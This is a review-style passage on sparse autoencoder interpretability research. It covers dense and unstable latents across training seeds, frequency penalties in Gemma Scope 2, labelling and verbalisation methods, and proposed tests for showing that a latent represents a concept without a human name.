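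This might explain some of the puzzling latents at the same layer. When features tend to occur together, the mixtures give both positive weights, and when they tend to exclude each other, one gets a negative weight. The invented mixture for latent 7541, which has both positive and negative weights, would fit that pattern. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not examine dense latents in Gemma, so nobody has shown that a low L0 produced that latent.

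Raising L0 only partly solves the problem. In the artificial data, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many latents stayed correct. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that an SAE's L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The SAEs in that test applied a single threshold to every latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold separately, performed better at high L0.

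A frequency penalty could cause the same error for individual latents. If a variable is present on 30% of tokens and the penalty holds its latent to 10%, that latent fires too rarely even if the overall L0 is right. Training would then favor mixing the variable into latents that fire on the remaining 20%. This is a prediction from the theory, and neither group has tested it.

### Gemma Scope 2 and separate paths for dense signals

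Google DeepMind later used a frequency penalty in a major release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents on each token close to a target, regardless of which latents are active, so the team added a second penalty on frequent latents. An aggressive version of this second penalty eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens, measured on about 51 million tokens.

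According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the collection was trained with a frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming. The earlier count of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B used the first Gemma Scope. If someone repeated that count on Gemma 3 with these SAEs and found no dense latents, the result would not show whether Gemma 3 has dense variables.

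McDougall and colleagues found that, even with the frequency penalty, more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model. The target L0 values run from about 10 to 150, below the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma 2 2B, although the best value may differ for Gemma 3.

The release also includes a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. This helps keep some latents general and reduces absorption. General latents are often frequent, so the Matryoshka loss and the frequency penalty may partly counteract each other.

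For dense signals in transcoders, Gemma Scope 2 offers a separate path. Some of its transcoders add a linear map from input to output, called an affine skip connection:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The last term is active on every token but does not count towards L0. It can represent the linear part of a neuron block's computation, so the transcoder needs no latents for that part. McDougall and colleagues found that the term improved reconstruction. In an example with the 1-billion-parameter model, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a prediction. Google DeepMind recommends the versions with skip connections.

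An SAE can use the same design only with a restriction. It is trained to reproduce its input, so an unrestricted linear path could copy x perfectly and leave the latents unused. Deng and colleagues limited the path to 24 dimensions, which removed many of the dense latents and kept their signal available for study. This seems a better compromise than a frequency penalty for anyone who wants readable latents but suspects that the dense signals are real. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have the penalty and no such path, so any dense variables in Gemma 3 must be spread over rarer latents, reduced to their strongest values or left in the reconstruction error.

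## Latents that do not reappear: 96 training runs on GPT-2 and a random network

A frequency penalty replaces dense latents with rarer ones, but rare latents can also be accidents of training. Many do not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For a block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 latents had a close counterpart in the other run. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and even with nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

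### How often each latent comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 of them active per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The team then took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95:

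$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i in the anchor, and the maximum runs over all latents in SAE k. Two unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so chance matches are not a concern. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other 95 runs (91 or more) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (4 or fewer).

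About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. The study also reports 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same setting, so the stable and unstable shares are approximate. The 75% is the figure to compare with the 30% and 42% above, although Paulo and Belrose used other models and larger dictionaries and also required the encoder directions to match.

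Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so both are far from dense. On a typical token, about 3 of the 64 active latents are unstable and 38 are stable.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) also found that rarer latents are less consistent. In Pythia 160M, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent, which fire on roughly 3% to 59% of tokens. The 0.96 seems to conflict with the result for Gemma 2 2B, where training with a new seed produced different latents in the same dense subspace. But the models and SAEs differ, and perhaps few of the 33 latents are dense.

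### Word fragments and capital letters

To see what stable and unstable latents respond to, Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3 32B, an open model, to write and score labels for them. Unstable latents mostly got labels about the surface form of words, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Stable latents more often got labels about phrases, grammar or meaning, such as names of languages or the phrase "so as to". Among labels that scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given 50 labels from each group but no description of the groups, GPT-5 sorted 100 new labels with 88% accuracy.

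Stable latents also had better label scores than unstable ones, and the share with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large. The scores are hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the test, each latent fires in 12 of its 14 test passages, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86. This may explain how one unstable latent's label passed the 0.7 cutoff. The label describes partial words with double letters in the middle, but only two of its seven examples, "Perr" and "Bonni", have double letters.

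### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues then set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured the damage. For every stable latent they removed in one test, they removed four unstable ones in another, because unstable latents activate less often. This overcorrects, since four average unstable latents together have about 1.6 times as many activations as one average stable latent.

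Even so, removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2's next-token loss rose only modestly when it ran on the altered reconstructions. Removing far fewer stable latents worsened both measures much more. On average, then, unstable latents contribute less each time they fire, though a few could still matter a great deal, for instance in completing a rare surname.

### Different directions in a shared region

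Unstable latents could be random leftovers, or they could be different ways of dividing up the same part of GPT-2's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They first estimated how many dimensions each group occupies, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values σ_k measure how far the group's decoder directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If the directions extend equally along 500 axes and not at all along the rest, the effective rank is 500. In equally large samples of latents, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents (59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable ones.

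Next, they took the main axes of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the unstable latents' directions in another run lay along them. The axes fitted the second run almost as well as the first. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because a random direction has about 59% of its squared length in a given 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions, then applying it to another run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its picks that are right, was about 0.7 in both runs. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable latents evidently occupy a recognisable region that recurs from run to run, although few of the individual directions do.

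### Eighty ordinary features and twenty in a plane

To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time. The latents for the twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly.

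A condition described by Song and colleagues explains the difference. Recovery requires that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector. If two combinations of eight features did, subtracting one from the other would leave at most sixteen directions that cancel out. Sixteen unrelated directions in 32 dimensions cannot cancel, so a sum of ordinary features can be split in only one way. In a plane, any three directions can cancel. Suppose the twenty directions are 18 degrees apart, and that g₁, g₂ and g₃ are three neighbours. Then

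$$g_1 + g_3 = 2\cos(18^\circ)\,g_2 \approx 1.90\,g_2$$

A sample that contains g₁ and g₃ looks exactly like one that contains a stronger g₂, and the incorrect explanation is sparser because it uses one feature instead of two. If each sample draws eight of the 100 features at random, about half of the samples contain two or more of the twenty. In those samples, the SAE must infer the whole combination from only two coordinates. Many sets of directions then reconstruct the data about equally well, and the seed can determine which set the SAE learns.

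Some information about the twenty features can still be recovered, because about a third of the samples contain exactly one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected samples in which a single unstable latent was active, added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution, and grouped the results into twenty clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions. But this method requires knowing that there are twenty features. Putting the recovered directions into the SAE also did not improve its reconstruction, so the training loss does little to favour them.

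Rotation within the plane does not fully explain the toy result. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so at that cutoff four latents spaced 90 degrees apart would match every direction in the plane. If the toy test used the same cutoff as the GPT-2 test, the learned latents must either leave much of the plane uncovered or contain parts of the other eighty features.

It is also unclear how much of the instability in real models has this cause. In the toy data, the features that SAEs fail to recover are the most crowded ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, expected the same in real SAEs but found the opposite. In Pythia 70M, latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.82, compared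 with 0.61 for activation frequency. This suggests that the typical unstable latent does not lie in a crowded plane. Unstable latents could still share a larger subspace, since latents in 450 dimensions can all be far apart.

Song and colleagues suggest that instability can also come from a shortage of latents. When their artificial data had more features than the SAE had latents, common features took up a disproportionate share of the latents. Different runs could then use the few remaining latents for different rare features. If so, an unstable latent may represent a real feature that most runs had no latent left to represent.

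### Longer training, larger dictionaries and other SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of the GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Larger dictionaries had mixed effects on the share of unstable latents, though they should reduce it if a shortage of latents were the main cause. At layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1%. At layer 10, the share rose from 3.1% to 4.0%, and at layer 7 of Pythia 160M it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. Stability also depends on the base model. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 1.3% of latents were unstable with the smallest dictionary, though only 56% were stable.

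The type of SAE makes a large difference even when the language model, the layer and the dictionary size stay the same:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
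| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. L1 SAEs have almost no unstable latents but reconstruct less accurately. However, the last JumpReLU SAE has a third as many unstable latents as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and explains just as much variance, so much of the instability must come from how the SAE is trained.

The encoder may be part of the reason latents do not reappear across seeds. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a slower procedure that searches for the best activations separately for each input. Across two vision models and two language models, including GPT-2 small, dictionaries from different seeds were 17.6% more similar than the average for six types of SAE. They were only 1.9% more similar than for the best of the six, though agreement in when latents fire improved by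 13.3%.

Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability by pooling latents from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE that started from them. This SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary one. During training, some latents moved back towards less stable directions. The researchers take this as a sign that those directions help with reconstruction and are not just random noise.

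TopK SAEs become more stable as k falls, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix features that occur together. Training rewards this mixing in every run, so some stable latents may be mixtures rather than single features.

### What counts as the same latent

All of these shares depend on the cutoff of 0.7, at which two directions have only about half of their squared length in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the shares but not the main patterns. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents in Pythia 70M also fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation.

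Matched latents can still have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effect of removing a latent from an image model's activations with the effect of removing its match from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12 to 70% of pairs passed. A rule that predicted well which pairs would pass required a cosine of at least 0.96 between their decoder directions, far above the 0.7 used for GPT-2. Nobody has run this test on the GPT-2 SAEs, so "stable" means only that a similar direction reappears.

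The GPT-2 runs also used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues, whose runs had the same limitation, think this makes latents easier to match. Changing the order as well might therefore reveal more instability. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent comes from a shared subspace. Bhalla and colleagues' work on curved variables suggests a related source of instability, since an SAE can divide a curve in more than one valid way.

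### Good labels from networks that have learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cutoffs, and most latents were unstable. Many still had high label scores, so a reader could not have told from the scores alone that the network had learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues had already found this failure in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest. Only the fresh-noise control stayed near chance.

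Random networks can produce latents with good labels because they pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists how strongly each one is present. A random weight matrix W turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE can still find latents that fire on the same inputs. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy data that random blocks of neurons may even make the structure sparser.

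Latents in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the randomised models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

Label scores can also be high when the network is trained but parts of the SAE are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point. The labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The version that stayed close to its starting point also lost only about 6% of the variance explained. An SAE can therefore do well without its directions moving far from where they began, which helps explain why seeds matter so much.

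A good label therefore does not prove that a latent matches a variable in the model. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. These citations are a real pattern in the text, and the latent's label scored 0.87 in a test where guessing would score 0.5. But the latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a different label.

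A missing label also doesn't prove that a latent is an artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues report 6,547 stable latents with labels that scored above 0.7 in the anchor SAE for GPT-2. If they labelled every latent, between 800 and 2,000 stable latents have no label scoring that high, depending on which of their two figures for the stable share is right. Some of these may be mixtures that the loss produces in every run. Others may resemble the line-counting latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which looked obscure until researchers varied the line length.

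## Newer labelling methods and the test of teaching a concept to people

A stable latent without a good label may still have a simple description that the usual examples hide. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common this is. They inspected by hand 200 random latents from a 262,000-latent SAE on Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the latent most had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was right for 23 of the other 45 and wrong for 22.

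Of the 200 latents, 177 had no label supported by their examples. A more careful reading of the same examples would have been enough to label 22 of these, about 12%. The other 155 need a different kind of evidence, if they can be labelled at all. The SAE belongs to Gemma Scope 2, whose frequency penalty suppresses dense latents. Few if any of the 155 can therefore be dense, so rare latents can evidently be just as hard to label as dense ones.

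### Labels from outputs and weights

Sun and colleagues found the alphabet latents by multiplying decoder directions by the unembedding matrix. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) turned the same calculation into a general labelling method. They gave GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens that a latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and asked for a description. In a second method, which includes the effects of later layers, they ran the model on 32 random snippets with the latent held at a high value and listed the tokens whose logits changed most.

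They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. For the output test, they amplified the latent while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same with two other randomly chosen latents. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

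For latents from residual stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels based on the matrix product. Assuming the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them about 24% of the time with the example-based labels and 35% with the matrix-based ones. The example-based labels did better than the matrix-based ones on the input test, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

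Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23, the labels described different aspects of the latent and made more sense together. For example, one latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

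Some latents have no label because no text in the labeller's collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these "dead" latents and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens and descriptions from their two methods. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in residual stream SAEs, but only 9% of those in SAEs on the outputs of neuron blocks. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. With so many attempts, some latents may have fired by chance, so these results should be compared with those from an equal number of prompts made of random tokens.

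Output labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect these labels to describe position poorly. The labels would also fail for the confidence latents in Gemma 2 2B, because the tokens those latents promote are mostly junk.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights of the SAE and the language model. They multiply a latent's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find the input tokens that should activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find the output tokens it promotes. They also calculate how the latent affects attention in the next layer. For latents i and j with decoder directions d_i and d_j, and leaving out normalisation, the score in one attention head is

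$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\,d_i)\cdot(W_K\,d_j)}{\sqrt{n_{head}}}$$

where W_Q and W_K produce the head's queries and keys, and n_head is their number of entries. A high score means that a token where latent i is active will tend to attend to a token where latent j is active.

Liu and Deng count a latent as "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and embedding and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes forms of "your" in several languages. About a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B meet these criteria on the output side. That share depends on the cutoffs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer, so it doesn't show that only a quarter of latents have a meaning.

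In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many latents pass on the input side but almost none pass on the output side. The reverse is true in the last layers. A labeller who used only outputs would therefore miss most of the early latents that are clearly connected to particular tokens.

The attention scores suggest that some latents with no coherent group of tokens help direct attention. Liu and Deng simulated how each latent, acting as a query, would divide a head's attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten latents received more than 95% of its attention. If attention were spread equally across 16,384 latents, any ten would receive 0.06%. Removing a specialist changed the head's attention far more than removing another latent that was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. The median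 ratio between the two changes was at least 43 in every comparison.

In the Gemma models, latents that failed the semantic test tended to have stronger attention scores than those that passed. Some of the failing latents may be hard to label because they help determine which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. The context-binding latents would be good candidates for this analysis. But Liu and Deng's main results do not separate dense latents from sparse ones, and identifying the head a latent affects does not establish what information the latent carries.

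### Models that put activations into words

SAEVerbalizer trains a language model to describe a direction without seeing any example texts. Meng and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a fixed prompt asking it to name a concept, and added a latent's decoder direction v to the activations of the last four tokens:

$$h' = h + 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here n̄ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, so every latent is injected with equal strength. They froze the layers up to the point of injection and trained the later ones to produce the latent's existing label. The largest training set had 48,000 latents, all with labels that another model had judged good.

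They then tested the model on new latents and used a judge to check whether its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, produced descriptions that agreed for 52.3% of latents that met the training standard and 56.1% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 80.5% for 200 latents from the start of the dictionary, where Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka loss favours general latents. Without the extra training, Gemma's descriptions agreed at most 2.5% of the time. The judge was lenient and accepted descriptions that were broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, or closely associated with them.

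These scores don't show whether the method works on latents that are hard to label. Every latent in the scored test sets already had a coherent pattern and a good label derived from the usual activating examples. The method could give fluent descriptions of the 155 latents without a visible pattern, but someone would have to test whether those descriptions were true.

Combining directions may be more useful for dense latents. When Meng and colleagues injected a latent for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". If an SAE has divided a dense subspace arbitrarily, researchers could inject many combinations of its latents and look for those that produce clear, repeatable descriptions. Reversing a direction is less straightforward. Reversing the one for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan", so researchers should test both ends of an antipodal pair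 separately.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in English instead of using a dictionary of latents. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

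Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward does not require a true explanation. Suppose that a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the reward, and replacing it with a false account would affect the reward only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

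Anthropic's own measurements fit this criticism. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description increased the error more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the input, so descriptions got some reward for being on topic even when they were wrong. The rate of invented claims did not fall during training. These measurements covered only claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

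Anthropic's researchers recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and testing them by other methods. In one case, the descriptions suggested that a model writing a couplet planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This steering result is good evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but the evidence doesn't come from the reconstruction score.

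Šekrst and Geld's distinction also applies to SAE labels that predict when a latent fires but not what it does. Natural language autoencoders have a further problem with variables that have no name, because all the information must pass through English. A variable that is hard to express in English may be part of the 20 to 40% of variation that is not recovered from the text, or it may appear as odd wording that a reader would ignore.

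### Whether a latent fires on new examples

Labels can also be too broad for the latent they describe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using the labels. They gave 15 texts that activated a latent to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

In an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. When people compared the new texts that failed to activate a latent with its real examples, they rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for further real examples. The failures therefore seem to come from the latents rather than the new texts, and absorption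 is one known cause.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. A larger dictionary may therefore have clearer labels but latents that fire on less of the text those labels describe.

The test is less suitable for the latents that are hardest to label. Tian and colleagues cut each latent's examples to about 20 tokens and kept only the latents that still fired on at least 90% of them. Latents that depend on a distant line break or the start of the document would often fail this requirement. Dense latents would pass it too easily, because they would fire somewhere in almost any text. A useful test would also need similar texts on which the latent should not fire.

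### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Better labelling can reveal a familiar concept that researchers had missed, but finding a concept that people do not yet have requires a different kind of search. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if a researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if it is well understood once found. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

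Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for less familiar concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a sparse direction v along which the activations z⁺ from the better line scored higher than the activations z⁻ from the worse one, so that v·z⁺ > v·z⁻.
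2. To test whether the concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if this weaker player then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild v from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. They kept the concept if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.
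4. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions with the same concepts.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability test and 17 or 18 passed both tests. All four grandmasters improved at solving the positions. This is good evidence that a network's activations can contain something useful that even leading experts have not yet learned. But four players are a small sample, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions.

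The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with human games. A concept can therefore pass because people rarely use it, even if a strong player could describe it in familiar terms. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the teachability test may include directions that AlphaZero uses but the weaker version could not learn from a few examples.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found another hint of unfamiliar concepts in a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50 to 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may have stopped storing information they no longer use.

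Chess makes such a study easier because AlphaZero plays better than its pupils and every position has a correct move for them to find. A latent in a language model has no such correct answers, so people would instead have to predict when the latent fires, or how the model's text changes when someone steers the latent.

### Words that only models treat as synonyms

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught concepts to a language model by giving it new words. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. The training examples paired requests that used the new word with answers that had the intended property, such as flattery or brevity.

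Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each new word moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples. Across seven properties, the words closed 92% of this gap on average. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, and replaced the word in the request with Gemma's description. Longer descriptions, which Gemini summarised from Gemma's answers to a set of questions, closed 83% of the gap. The best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

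After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people would not expect them to have this effect.

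Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the embedding that training started with. The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for answers that overuse "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect on the answers. A model's account of a new word therefore needs testing, just as an automatic label does.

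Machine-only synonyms show that a model can connect words and concepts in unfamiliar ways, but the concept behind "lack" is ordinary brevity. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a concept without a human name in another experiment, where they trained a new word for answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. People can measure this property but would struggle to recognise it by reading the answers. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the new word, compared with 28.1% when its prompt contained five examples.

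The method could help with the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers could steer the model with latent 7541 in many texts, train a new word on the results, and ask the model to describe the word. If the description and the steering had the same effect on texts not used in training, that would be evidence that the latent has a fixed meaning.

### A standard for concepts without a human name

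Together, these studies suggest four requirements for showing that a latent represents a concept without a human counterpart:

| Requirement | Test | Main alternative it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The direction returns when the SAE is retrained with a new seed and data order | An accident of one training run |
| Causal | Changing it alters the output more than an equally strong change along a comparable direction | A signal that later layers ignore |
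| Predictive | A rule fixed in advance predicts when it fires and what it does in new text | A pattern read into selected examples |
| Teachable | People learn to make these predictions from examples | A rule that only another model can follow |

No single test is enough, and even the teaching test could mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that people might learn to predict when a random direction activates in a narrow collection of texts. A teaching experiment should therefore include a second group that learns from a random direction with the same activation frequency, and test both groups on different kinds of text.

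The basic experiment can be small. A person could study examples and then judge 40 new passages, half of which activate the latent. Someone who was guessing would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. For a dense latent, the person should judge marked tokens instead of whole passages.

A latent that passes all four tests could still represent something familiar. Before claiming to have found a new concept, researchers should compare their rule with named alternatives such as position, line length, word class, the next letter and the model's uncertainty. Failing to teach people the concept would not prove that the latent is an artefact. People may need better examples, or the model may use a property too complicated for them to learn.

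Of the cases so far, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to meeting the requirements, but it has an obvious human name. There is much less evidence for the unnamed candidates. Latent 7541 still needs a steering test against random directions and a match in an SAE trained with another seed. GPT-2's stable latents with low label scores have passed only a test of stability. The studies of these candidates did not include an attempt to teach them to people.
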